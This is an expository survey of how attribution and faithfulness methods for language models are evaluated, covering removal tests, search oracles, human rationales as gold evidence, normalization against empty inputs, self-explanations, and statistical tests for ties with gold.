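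Many methods score every token but don't say how many to delete. For these, DeYoung and colleagues suggest deleting as many tokens as annotators marked on average in the same dataset. Human annotation then determines how many tokens are deleted, but the annotators' own choices of tokens aren't tested. They also delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results, and do the same with random scores. On their fact-checking data, the average comprehensiveness was 0.037 for attention weights, 0.034 for random scores and 0.212 for LIME. Without the random baseline, one might have credited attention weights with a small effect that deleting random tokens also produces.

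### ContextCite's test

Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted to do what they call contributive attribution, which means identifying the text that caused a model to write a statement, whether or not that text supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, a contributive method should return the misread sentence, while a search for supporting text might return nothing. Annotations of supporting text would be the wrong standard, so the researchers evaluated methods only by how the text they identified affected the model.

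Their main score is the top-*k* log-probability drop, which is the removal drop for the *k* units that a method ranks highest. They added a second score, the linear datamodeling score, to check the whole ranking. To compute it, they delete random sets of units. For each deletion, they record the probability of the original answer and add up the method's scores for the remaining units. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded probabilities, so it is high when the method's scores correctly order the deletions by severity. This test is close to the stricter definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which requires scores to predict the effects of changes to the input.

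The paper's own method, also named ContextCite, deletes random sets of sentences, fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities, and uses its weights as scores. In one example, 32 such deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. This works because an answer usually depends on few sentences. Even in long texts, there were often only a few sentences whose removal at least doubled or halved the probability of a statement.

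The ContextCite experiments used two language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries. Each test deleted the top one, three or five sentences. ContextCite consistently matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention weights came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

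### Human annotation, the search oracle and leave-one-out

When a paper reports that a method comes close to the best possible evidence, it may be comparing the method with human annotations or with the model's own behaviour. Papers use three standards for this comparison.

Human annotation is the most common kind of gold evidence. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) relies on human labels for whether each sentence supports the answer, and mentions ContextCite's scores as a way to evaluate causal attribution. Some researchers also use human labels to judge which sentences caused the output. For *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), which is about AI agents, five annotators marked the sentences "most likely to contribute to the model's final action". The best method, which is based on removal, ranked a marked sentence first in 94% of cases. But the annotators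 could only estimate what had influenced the agent, so this figure measures the method's agreement with people's expectations about the model. To find out whether those expectations were right, one would also have to remove the sentences the annotators marked.

A search oracle is the evidence with the largest removal drop among all candidates of a given size. Finding it requires no annotation, but it does require deleting every candidate in turn, which is practical only for small sets. A text of 98 sentences has 98 candidates if the evidence is one sentence, and 152,096 if it is three.

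Exact leave-one-out scores list the removal drop for each unit when it is deleted on its own. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the formula in log probabilities and applies it through AttriBoT, which approximates the scores faster. The aim here is to reproduce the whole list of scores. If the evidence is a single unit, the top-scoring unit is also the search oracle. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that this no longer holds for larger sets. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, so both have low scores, but deleting both may have a larger effect than deleting any other pair.

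A method can beat human annotation in a removal test, but it can never beat a search oracle of the same size. The gap to the oracle is therefore never negative on any question, while a method that "nearly reaches the oracle" may have a negative gap to gold. The annotator and the oracle both choose passage A in the Chrysler Building example, but in the Eiffel Tower example the annotator chooses A and the oracle chooses B, so a method can match only one of them.

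A method can get closer to one standard while moving further from another. The method of Cheng and colleagues imitates leave-one-out scores, but it often agreed with people better than those scores did. Measured against the scores, every such difference counts as an error.

### A method close to the search oracle

Ding and colleagues ran both an agreement test and a removal test on the same set of methods. They wanted to find the evidence for short spans of an answer, such as "one million dollars" in "The company earned one million dollars in 2012". The basic version of their method, AttnUnion, takes the two prompt tokens with the highest attention weights for each token of the span and combines them. The full version, AttnUnionDep, analyzes the sentence's grammar to add the evidence for related words, such as "company", "earned" and "2012".

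They compared these with two earlier methods. HSSAvg averages the model's internal representations of the span and looks for the most similar eight-token stretch in the documents. CCI is the gradient-based method that Qi and colleagues also used.

For the removal test, the language models Qwen2 7B and Llama2 7B wrote new answers to the questions in the QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN datasets. The researchers picked out the answer tokens that depended on the documents, had each method choose evidence for them, deleted that evidence and measured the drop. They also tested a random choice and a search oracle, which uses no human judgement and simply tries every passage and keeps the one whose deletion causes the largest drop.

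On QuoteSum with answers by Qwen2, the average drop was 0.81 for a random passage, 6.17 for AttnUnionDep and 6.41 for the oracle. AttnUnionDep therefore closed about 96% of the gap between random choice and the oracle. The share was about 95% with answers by Llama2, and 86% to 87% on VERI-GRAN, which has many more candidates. The 2025 published version of the paper has the same figures as the December 2024 preprint.

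The table shows the drops next to the results of the agreement test, which measured how often a method chose the passage or sentence that annotators had marked. Qwen2 generated the answers for the removal test and supplied the internal values for every method.

| Method | QuoteSum: agreement | QuoteSum: drop | VERI-GRAN: agreement | VERI-GRAN: drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | – | 0.81 | – | 0.13 |
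| AttnUnion | 79.4% | 4.08 | 70.9% | 2.39 |
| CCI | 71.3% | 5.70 | 64.5% | 3.47 |
| HSSAvg | 80.4% | 5.85 | 67.1% | 3.47 |
| AttnUnionDep | 93.3% | 6.17 | 84.6% | 3.48 |
| Search oracle | – | 6.41 | – | 4.03 |

On VERI-GRAN, AttnUnionDep agreed with the annotators 17.5 percentage points more often than HSSAvg did, but their drops were nearly equal, at 3.48 and 3.47. AttnUnion also had higher agreement than HSSAvg, but its drop was almost a third smaller. On QuoteSum, AttnUnion and HSSAvg had nearly the same agreement but very different drops, while CCI had the lowest agreement of the four methods and a drop not far below HSSAvg's. Agreement and the removal test rank the methods too differently for agreement to be a good substitute for the test.

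This comparison calls for caution because a method's agreement and its drop were measured on different text. The agreement test used the answers that came with the datasets, because only those had annotated evidence. The removal test used answers that Qwen2 and Llama2 wrote, and a different procedure chose the spans. HSSAvg might have lost to AttnUnionDep on the annotated answers because of spans that were rare in the models' answers.

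The two tests may also have used different units. Annotators marked whole passages in QuoteSum but single sentences in VERI-GRAN, which has about 69 candidate sentences per question. The formula for the removal test refers to deleting a "document", and the paper doesn't explain what that means for VERI-GRAN. If it means a whole document, a method that picked the wrong sentence in the right document would score lower on agreement but produce the same drop, which alone could explain the result. The small drop for random choice, 0.13, suggests that the researchers deleted sentences, since choosing randomly among a few documents would remove the important one fairly often. But this is weak evidence, because the random drop on QuoteSum is also lower than one would expect with an average of 3.4 passages per question.

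Ding and colleagues couldn't run the removal test on human evidence because nobody had annotated the new answers. But if the gold evidence for each span were one passage, removing it could not cause a larger drop than the oracle's. The average gap to gold for AttnUnionDep on QuoteSum would then be at most 6.41 − 6.17 = 0.24, and it might be negative.

Ding and colleagues also used Llama2's attention weights to choose the evidence for answers written by Qwen2. The drop was 6.18, slightly more than with Qwen2's own weights. They present this as an advantage, because the method can work on models whose internal values are secret. But it also means that a method can produce a large drop and come close to the oracle without any information about the inside of the model that wrote the answer. On these datasets, answers mostly repeat the wording of a passage, so finding the passage with the same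 words may be enough.

### Human and automatic evidence in the same test

Measuring the gap to gold properly requires human and automatic evidence for the same answer, deleted in the same way. Few studies have both. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) developed a method that reads evidence from a single attention head. They compared its choices with annotated evidence on datasets with short answers, and measured the change in log probability on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets with long answers. The method did well on both tests, but no answer was scored on both because the tests were split between datasets, as Ding and colleagues split them between answers.

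Yuan and colleagues' study of long documents comes closest to a direct comparison. They took questions whose required fact appears in more than one place and gave models six pages that included both the annotated region and a copy. They then covered either the region marked by the benchmark's annotators or a larger set of regions found by an automatic search, and counted how many correct answers stayed correct. In three models, 76% to 86% of correct answers stayed correct with the human evidence covered, compared with only 32% to 38% with the automatic evidence covered. Measured by the share of correct answers that covering the evidence spoils, the gap to gold is −42 to −48 percentage points, a large advantage for the automatic evidence. For a fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the share that stayed correct fell from 94% to 69%.

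This advantage is partly built into the test. The automatic set always contains the human region plus any copies the search accepts, so covering it should nearly always do at least as much damage. To check whether the amount of covered text could explain the difference, the researchers covered the human region together with unrelated text of the same extra area. Survival changed by less than five points in either direction, so the copies mattered, not just the area. A cruder search, which covered every block containing a key number or phrase, reduced survival further, to between 8% and 21%, and would have ranked first on survival alone. But it covered three times the area, and only about a quarter of the blocks it added were real copies.

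The figures also rest on 25 to 29 correct answers for each of the three models, and they measure whether an answer is still correct, not how far its log probability falls. A drop of 4.0 might leave one answer correct and make another wrong. The human annotation did much better on facts that the researchers had selected because they appeared in only one place. When the annotated region was covered, only 11% to 20% of correct answers stayed correct in the same three models.

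*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compares human and automatic evidence with a test closer to sufficiency. The researchers looked for evidence that is enough for a vision-language model to repeat its answer, then checked whether it included the view that a benchmark had annotated as supporting the answer. In 175 of 504 cases, exactly one set of evidence reproduced the answer, and in 152 of these (87%) that set contained the annotated view. When the models named a single set as their evidence, it contained the annotated view in 283 of 291 cases (97%). The models' statements about their evidence seem to have matched the human annotation more often than their behaviour did, but the ten-point difference is only suggestive because the two percentages come from different selections of cases.

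## How human evidence scores when tested on models

The gap between an automatic method's attributions and the gold annotations is informative only if removing the gold evidence affects the model's answer. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) made the first systematic check of this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They treated human annotations like the output of an attribution method and measured their sufficiency and comprehensiveness on trained classifiers. Many of the annotations scored badly, sometimes because of the annotator and sometimes because of the model or the metric.

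### Six datasets and four kinds of model

Four of the datasets came from ERASER: the film reviews, e-SNLI, FEVER and MultiRC. The other two were WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short snippets from film reviews. On each dataset, Carton and colleagues trained two simple classifiers (logistic regression and a random forest), an LSTM (an older kind of neural network) and RoBERTa (a pretrained language model), which was the most accurate of the four.

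They reversed ERASER's sufficiency so that 1 is the best score, and counted any rise in confidence as no change:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(*â* | *x*) − *p*(*â* | *e* alone))

On RoBERTa, the average comprehensiveness of the human marks ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5, meaning that deleting everything people had marked lowered the probability of the model's label by about 30 to 50 percentage points on average. A drop near 50 points can mean that the remaining text was useless to the model, because an unbiased model with no information gives each of two possible labels a probability of 0.5.

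The same marks scored differently on different models. Comprehensiveness was very low on the simple classifiers, but sufficiency was higher on them than on RoBERTa in five of the six datasets. These differences probably reflect the classifiers more than the marks. On SST, for example, logistic regression often gave its predicted label a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, which can't fall very far when words are removed.

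Annotation guidelines predicted the scores poorly. The film-review annotators were not instructed to find all the evidence, yet their marks had the second-highest comprehensiveness on RoBERTa. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off, so the same marks can score differently on two equally accurate copies of a model.

### Bad annotations and misleading scores

Carton and colleagues illustrate the problems with four examples:

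| Dataset | What the annotator marked | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | an album's release date, but not its title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| WikiAttack | one of two personal attacks | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| e-SNLI | "sits" and "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| WikiAttack | nothing, in a polite comment | 0.971 | 0.0 |

In the FEVER example, the model must check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The source text names the album in one sentence and gives the date in the next, which begins "It was released". An annotator who has just read the first sentence knows what "It" refers to, but the model's confidence disappears when it sees only the marked text, which doesn't name the album.

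The annotator of the abusive comment made a different mistake, marking only one of its two attacks. The marked attack is enough for the model to recognise abuse, so sufficiency is perfect. But when the researchers delete it, the other attack remains and the prediction hardly changes. The WikiAttack guidelines asked for every attack, so the annotation is incomplete, though the guidelines for film reviews would have allowed the same omission.

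The premise describes a man sitting on a couch, and the hypothesis describes him lying on it. The e-SNLI annotator correctly marked the two words that carry the contradiction. Carton and colleagues attribute the low sufficiency score to the model, which they say had not learned that these words conflict. The model may also have handled a two-word input poorly because it was trained on whole sentences. As a measure of faithfulness, though, the low score might be correct, because the model may have relied on other words too.

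Annotators had nothing to mark in the polite comment, so their annotation was empty. Because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty input, the empty annotation gets almost perfect sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness.

### Normalizing against an empty input

To correct for this kind of bias, Carton and colleagues measure how much the whole text contributes to the model's confidence. They call this the null difference, where ∅ is an empty input:

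*N* = max(0, *p*(*â* | *x*) − *p*(*â* | ∅))

An empty selection has a sufficiency of 1 − *N*, and a selection of the whole text has a comprehensiveness of *N*. The normalized scores use these as reference points:

normalized sufficiency = (sufficiency − (1 − *N*)) / *N*

normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / *N*

The researchers limited both scores to between 0 and 1. For the polite comment, *N* is 1 − 0.971 = 0.029, and both normalized scores are 0. Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 0.95 with the full text, 0.65 without the evidence and 0.55 with no text at all. Comprehensiveness is 0.30, but *N* is 0.40, so the evidence accounts for 75% of what the text contributed.

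Normalization showed that the marks for "no attack" in WikiAttack were barely more informative than an empty selection. In FEVER, deleting the evidence had affected "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions, but the two labels had similar scores after normalization, so the difference had come from the model's bias. In the film reviews and MultiRC, the marks remained more comprehensive for negative labels than for positive ones even after normalization.

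*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) adopts the same correction, with a sequence of zeros as the empty input. The correction works poorly when *N* is small. Logistic regression's predictions on SST had such low confidence that even small changes in probability produced high normalized scores. Normalization also doesn't correct for length, since a random third of a text would usually score above zero. Correcting for length requires the comparison with random evidence.

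### Retraining on the marked words

A model trained on full texts may do badly on isolated words simply because it wasn't trained on such input. Carton and colleagues therefore compared RoBERTa's accuracy in three conditions: trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts but tested on the marked words, and trained and tested on the marked words. They expected the first condition to give the highest accuracy.

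In four of the six datasets, at least one of the other two did better. Retraining on the marked words improved accuracy on those words in four datasets, most clearly in e-SNLI. Sufficiency was also a poor predictor of accuracy. MultiRC had a sufficiency of 0.85 and SST's was almost identical, but accuracy was higher than on the full text for MultiRC and lower for SST.

Carton and colleagues distinguish the "incidental" fidelity of human marks to an existing model from their "potential" fidelity to a model retrained on them. Only incidental fidelity concerns faithfulness, because retraining produces a different model. The retrained model's accuracy shows how much the marks reveal about the correct label, which may include cues the annotators did not intend. In e-SNLI, annotators marked close to 40% of the text in entailment pairs but 16% in neutral pairs, where the rules barred them from marking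 the premise. A retrained model could learn to answer "neutral" whenever the premise is missing.

Later work also found sufficiency hard to interpret. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested human marks on four small pretrained models, using ERASER's version of the score. BERT was generally less confident when given only the marked words than when given the full text, but ModernBERT was generally more confident. The researchers then trained the models to direct attention to the marked words, and found no reliable link between sufficiency and any benefit from this. They conclude that the score measures the influence of the unmarked text and propose calling it "contextual impact". Their finding that models were more often correct on texts with high contextual impact is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score starts from the probability of the correct label, which is high by definition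 when the model is right.

The same study compared two ways of merging annotators' markings on HateXplain. Keeping every word any annotator had marked gave better sufficiency on all four models than keeping only the words all of them had marked. This is unsurprising, since the first set is longer, but it means the merging rule affects how well "human evidence" scores.

### Fidelity curves

Selecting the whole text gives perfect sufficiency and the highest possible normalized comprehensiveness, so neither score penalises useless words. To look for such words in the human selection, Carton and colleagues drop a random 5% of the marked words, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and plot the average normalized scores at each step. The dropped words count as unmarked, so they are left out when the model is given only the evidence and included when it is given the rest of the text.

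How quickly the two scores fall indicates what the selection contains:

| Marked words | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few, each informative | fast | fast |
| Redundant | slowly | fast |
| Largely irrelevant | slowly | slowly |
| Dependent on each other | fast | slowly |

In the Chrysler Building example, an annotator might mark both necessary passages, A with the year and B with the architect's name. If the selection omits B, sufficiency falls sharply because A alone can't support the answer. Comprehensiveness barely falls, because B alone can't support the answer either, so deleting only A hurts the prediction nearly as much as deleting both. When the evidence is redundant, the model can answer from any one piece. Omitting one from the selection then hardly affects sufficiency but greatly reduces comprehensiveness, because the omitted piece stays in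 the text when the rest is deleted.

The curves for WikiAttack, SST and especially the film reviews showed redundancy. Those for e-SNLI and MultiRC showed dependence, which makes sense for MultiRC because its questions require several sentences. In FEVER, both scores fell fast. The paper describes this as a sign of irrelevance, but by its own scheme it should indicate short, informative evidence. With only six datasets, Carton and colleagues could not tell how much of the pattern came from the type of task and how much from the annotation instructions.

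### Language models that ignore the input

Asking a language model which words it relied on provides a third kind of evidence. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared these self-explanations with human marks and with three attribution methods based on attention or gradients. They used e-SNLI, FEVER and about 100 short biographies labelled with a medical occupation. To test faithfulness, they masked as many words as annotators had marked and counted how often the model's label changed.

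At first the test hardly worked, because the models mostly predicted a single label. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the e-SNLI pairs. On e-SNLI and FEVER, masking every word of the input changed fewer than 2% of the labels from Mistral and Llama 2. Masking the evidence humans had marked in FEVER changed 1.7% of Mistral's labels, while masking random words changed 12.2%, so random words would have scored higher than the human evidence.

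Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the three open models on each task, which reduced the bias. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed afterwards, with the best of the three attribution methods in each case:

| Model and dataset | Human marks | Best attribution | Self-explanation | Random words | All words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, e-SNLI | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.3 | 27.0 | 68.7 |
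| Mistral, FEVER | 18.7 | 12.3 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 23.0 |
| Mistral, biographies | 14.2 | 16.8 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama 2, e-SNLI | 50.0 | 46.7 | 33.0 | 26.7 | 57.3 |
| Llama 2, FEVER | 14.3 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 20.4 | 16.8 | 14.2 | 5.3 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3, e-SNLI | 51.0 | 46.0 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3, FEVER | 18.0 | 14.0 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 22.3 | 18.8 | 16.1 | 0.9 | 73.2 |

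Human marks had the largest effect in seven of the nine cases. Fayyaz and colleagues write that the methods consistently fell short of the human marks. With Mistral, however, one method tied with them on e-SNLI and two were slightly ahead on the biographies, the better one by about three texts. Self-explanations did worse than random words on e-SNLI with two of the models, possibly in part because models sometimes named too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left less to mask.

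Explanations that agreed more with the human marks were not always more faithful to the model. On the biographies, the fine-tuned Llama 3's self-explanations had an F1 of 59.8 against those marks, compared with 46.7 for the gradient-based method that did best on the masking test. Masking the self-explanations still changed slightly fewer labels than that method did, though the difference was again only about three texts.

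### Conflicting results on self-explanations

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) found that self-explanations were at least as faithful as human marks, while attribution methods generally did worse than both. They tested Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral, without fine-tuning, on film-review snippets and on news articles that might contain signs of forced labour. To measure faithfulness, they masked the selected words step by step and tracked how far the model's preference for its answer fell. On one type of forced-labour evidence, the self-explanations had a kappa of only 0.12 to 0.17 with the human marks, so the two could have similar effects without sharing many words.

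The attribution methods did badly partly because they gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens a text. The procedure also put them at a disadvantage. Human marks and self-explanations don't rank words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them by repeatedly finding the words whose masking caused the largest drop, while the attribution methods used their own rankings. When the researchers masked the self-explained words in random order, the sharp early drop disappeared, so much of the apparent advantage came from the search. The comparison between self-explanations and human marks is fairer because both used the search, but it covers only correct answers and can't show which words led a model to its errors.

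*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests don't suit self-explanations at all, because asking a model to explain itself may change its decision, and because the tests assume that each part of the input contributes separately. The second objection also applies to human marks, since the fidelity curves for e-SNLI and MultiRC show that marked words often affect the model's prediction only in combination.

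Deletion may also be too crude to separate good evidence from mediocre evidence. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested eight methods in several variants, and average comprehensiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.32. They blame the unnatural texts that deletion creates. They propose instead to give a multilingual model a sentence and its translation, and check whether a method gives matching words similar scores. On this test the variants ranged from about 0 to 0.72, and the highest-scoring method was not the one that agreed best with human highlights. But consistency isn't quite faithfulness, because a method that always favoured nouns would also do well. If Zaman and Belinkov are right about deletion, a difference of 0.02 in comprehensiveness between a method and the human annotation is hard to interpret, because it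 is half the range between their best and worst methods.

### Giving models only the gold pages

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, ran a test closer to sufficiency on long PDF documents. Four open Qwen models answered questions first from a whole document, then from only the pages with the gold evidence. Their answer correctness scores rose by 2.0 to 5.3 points on a 100-point scale. When the models started with several documents, keeping only the one with the evidence raised scores by 5.0 to 13.4 points. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gained the most, rising from 53.3 to 66.7.

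The gold pages therefore contained what the models needed, and the rest of the material made them less accurate. But the test counts correct answers, whereas sufficiency measures whether the model repeats the answer it gave from the full document. If a model answers wrongly from the full document and correctly from the gold page, its score rises, even though the gold page can't explain the wrong answer. The researchers also didn't delete the gold pages to see whether the models had used them.

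The gold evidence in CiteVQA wasn't annotated by humans either. An automated pipeline hid one piece of candidate evidence at a time and kept each piece whose removal made a strong model fail to answer. Experts then checked 200 examples and rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5. The pipeline discarded questions for which no single piece was essential, so it would probably discard a question like the one about the Eiffel Tower if both passages were candidates. Gold evidence selected this way has a large removal effect by design, at least on the model used to select it.

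### Gold evidence as the standard in a gap score

Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers can't simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. Researchers who report a gap score therefore also need to report the effect of the gold evidence itself, the effect of random evidence and the effect of removing everything. With the fine-tuned Mistral, for example, the best attribution method tied with human marks on e-SNLI and slightly beat them on the biographies. Masking the human marks changed 73% as many labels as masking the whole text on e-SNLI, but only 17% as many on the biographies, so the standard that the method beat there accounted for little of the model's behaviour.

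Gaps should also be reported separately for each label, excluding cases where the correct annotation is empty. A polite comment in WikiAttack has an empty annotation, so the gold drop is zero whatever the model predicts, and a method that selects a few harmless words will match that score. Enough of these cases can bring the average gap close to zero even if the method misses most of the personal attacks.

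A gap measured on one model may not hold for another, even with the same texts and annotations. Masking the text that humans had marked in the biographies changed 44.0% of Mistral's labels before fine-tuning and 14.2% afterwards, probably because the model had learned to use other clues.

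## What a tie with gold evidence can mean

In a removal test, other selections of text can have a larger drop than the gold annotation. A gap to gold of zero is therefore not necessarily the best possible score, unlike in most machine-learning tests, where the human answer is the best a system can give.

### Why gold is not a ceiling

The search oracle has the largest drop of any set the same size as the gold annotation. The gold annotation is one of these sets, so it matches the oracle only if no other set has a larger drop. Otherwise, at least one set of that size has a negative gap to gold, and a method that finds one beats the annotator.

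How easy that is depends on the number of candidates. With three passages, an annotator has a fair chance of picking the most influential one by luck. But a 20-word sentence contains 15,504 different sets of five words. Suppose the five words an annotator marked have a larger drop than 99% of these sets. About 155 sets have an even larger drop. The annotator gets one try and never sees the model, while someone who tries 100 sets at random has a 63% chance of hitting at least one of the 155, and with 1,000 tries is almost certain to.

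Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, ran a random search of this kind on text classifiers. They drew random selections of words, scored each one with the test itself and kept the best. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per text. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, but LIME did better on comprehensiveness in most. A search that improved its selections step by step did better still. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, average comprehensiveness was 52 percentage points for LIME, 56 for random search and 73 for the stepwise search.

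Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, searched for the word ranking with the highest comprehensiveness by building rankings one word at a time and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They tested the search on a sentiment classifier with sentences averaging 19 words. Comprehensiveness, averaged over every number of deleted words, was 0.218 for random rankings, 0.682 for LIME (the best of five existing methods) and 0.740 for the search. The true maximum may be higher, because the search doesn't try every ranking. The search took slightly less time than LIME, and Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts the score as a measure of quality would use a method that doesn't search for the best value.

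One possible reason is that a search exploits quirks of the model, such as a word that matters only in one odd fragment of the sentence. Zhou and Shah checked for this by shuffling the rankings slightly. The search's comprehensiveness fell a little faster than the other methods' but stayed the highest, so they found at most slight overfitting. Long documents contain far more fragments to exploit, so a check on short sentences can't rule out the problem there.

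An annotation can be correct even if a search finds something that scores higher on the removal test. Annotators mark text that supports an answer, and passage A states that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, even if the model barely used it. Zhou and Shah give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that may work by detecting surgical markings. A dermatologist would annotate the lesion. If covering the surgical marking lowers the model's confidence more than covering the lesion does, the marking scores higher on the removal test, but the dermatologist is still right about what indicates cancer. Checking an annotation requires reading the marked text to see whether it supports the answer.

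### How a tie comes about

The most favourable explanation of a tie is that the annotator and the method both picked evidence the model used. In the Chrysler Building example, a method that also picks passage A ties with the annotator at 4.0, a drop large enough to show that the model relied on the passage. This explanation requires both drops to be large. If the model learned the answer in training, both drops are near zero and almost any two passages tie.

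Two different passages can also tie. In the table, the annotator picks passage A and the method picks passage B, and the numbers are removal drops:

| How the model uses the passages | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It needs both | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Each adds separate support | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| It can answer from either | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

The gap to gold and the agreement score are both zero in every row. The Chrysler Building question is close to the first row. A film review that praises the acting in one passage and the script in another might fit the second. In the last row, the passages state the same fact, so removing either one alone barely affects the model.

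Only the last column separates these cases. Subtracting the two single drops from the joint drop gives −3.8 when the model needs both passages, 0 when their effects add up, and 3.8 when one can replace the other. If a paper reports only single deletions, readers can't tell which case produced the tie. In the last row, the method would also have tied with the annotator if it had picked an irrelevant passage with a drop of 0.1.

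Redundancy of this kind helps explain why so many answers stayed correct when Yuan and colleagues covered only the region annotators had marked. When they covered every place they had found the fact, the share of answers that stayed correct fell to between 20% and 31% in three models, and to 53% in GPT-6.1 Sol. Comparing the two conditions, they conclude that 41% to 56% of the correct answers depended on the fact but not on the marked region. They add that the second test doesn't show which copy the model read. If two regions state the same fact, covering one, the other or both can't show which one the model used.

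The same thing happens with single words. Zhou and Shah's example is the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", which stays positive whichever single adjective you delete. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case, a team of AI agents in which every agent has an identical clone. Removing one agent changes little because its clone can do the same work, so every agent gets a low leave-one-out score.

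The Shapley value, a way of sharing credit that comes from game theory, avoids this collapse by averaging the effect of removing a unit over every order of removal. In the last row of the table, removing passage A has an effect of 0.1 if it goes first and 3.9 if it goes second, so its Shapley value is 2.0. Its value is nearly the same in the first two rows (2.1 and 2.0), so the Shapley value gives redundant passages credit but no longer shows that they are redundant.

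Deleting random groups of passages did not help in *Cited but Unused*, even though some groups should contain both copies. In identifying which source a claim came from, leave-one-out had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, with 64 random deletions per claim, had 0.51 on one of them, which is no better than chance. The paper's explanation is that a model can reproduce a claim from the remaining passages or from memory, which deleting passages cannot remove.

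Coarse units can also produce a tie. Suppose an annotator marks the third sentence of a document and a method picks the seventeenth. Deleting each sentence on its own gives drops of 3.5 and 0.1, but deleting the whole document gives a drop of 4.0 for both. Any other sentence in that document would also have scored 4.0, so a random sentence from the same document as the gold one is a useful control.

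Finally, wins and losses can cancel out, as the gaps of −0.25 and 0.2 for the Eiffel Tower and Chrysler Building questions nearly do. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same effect when comparing two ways of compressing the same model. Their accuracies on 1,000 maths problems differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.12% of the answers were right only with the first version and 8.54% only with the second. Singh also examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

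### Testing for a tie

To show that a method ties with gold, researchers need the gap for each question, not just two averages. Some answers depend on the passages much more than others, so drops vary widely between questions, but the gold drop and the method's drop tend to rise and fall together. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 3.0 and their correlation is 0.9. The variance of the gap is then

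3.0² + 3.0² − 2 × 0.9 × 3.0 × 3.0 = 1.8

for a standard deviation of 1.34. If the researchers ignored the pairing and treated the drops as two independent samples, the variance would be 18, and they would need ten times as many questions for the same precision.

They also need a margin, the largest gap they would still call negligible. A random baseline helps in choosing it. If the average drop is 4.0 for gold evidence and 1.0 for a random choice, gold evidence gains 3.0 over a random choice, and a margin of 0.3 lets the method fall short by a tenth of that gain. In the Chrysler Building example, where a random passage already has an expected drop of 2.67, the same margin would be more than a fifth of the gain.

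The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.3, one test checks whether the average gap is below 0.3 and the other whether it is above −0.3. At the usual 5% level, both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the average gap lies entirely between these limits. The table shows what would happen with an observed gap of 0.1 and the standard deviation of 1.34:

| Questions | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Tie within 0.3? |
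| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | −0.28 to 0.48 | −0.22 to 0.42 | no | not shown |
| 400 | −0.03 to 0.23 | −0.01 to 0.21 | no | yes |
| 2,500 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.14 | yes | yes |

It is a common mistake to call a result like the one in the first row a tie. With 50 questions the difference isn't significant, but the true gap could easily be 0.4. If a test is small enough, the difference between almost any two methods won't be significant. With 2,500 questions the difference is significant but too small to matter.

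Researchers should fix the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose one that the data happen to meet. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) is a good example to follow because it justifies its margin in advance. It compares ratings of the same passage under two conditions, using a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, or about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. It also gives results for margins of 5 and 7 points.

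*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one the data would support. This is the absolute size of the gap plus 1.645 standard errors, which comes to 0.21 in the example with 400 questions. Readers then have to decide whether 0.21 is small, which they can do only if the paper also gives the gold and random drops.

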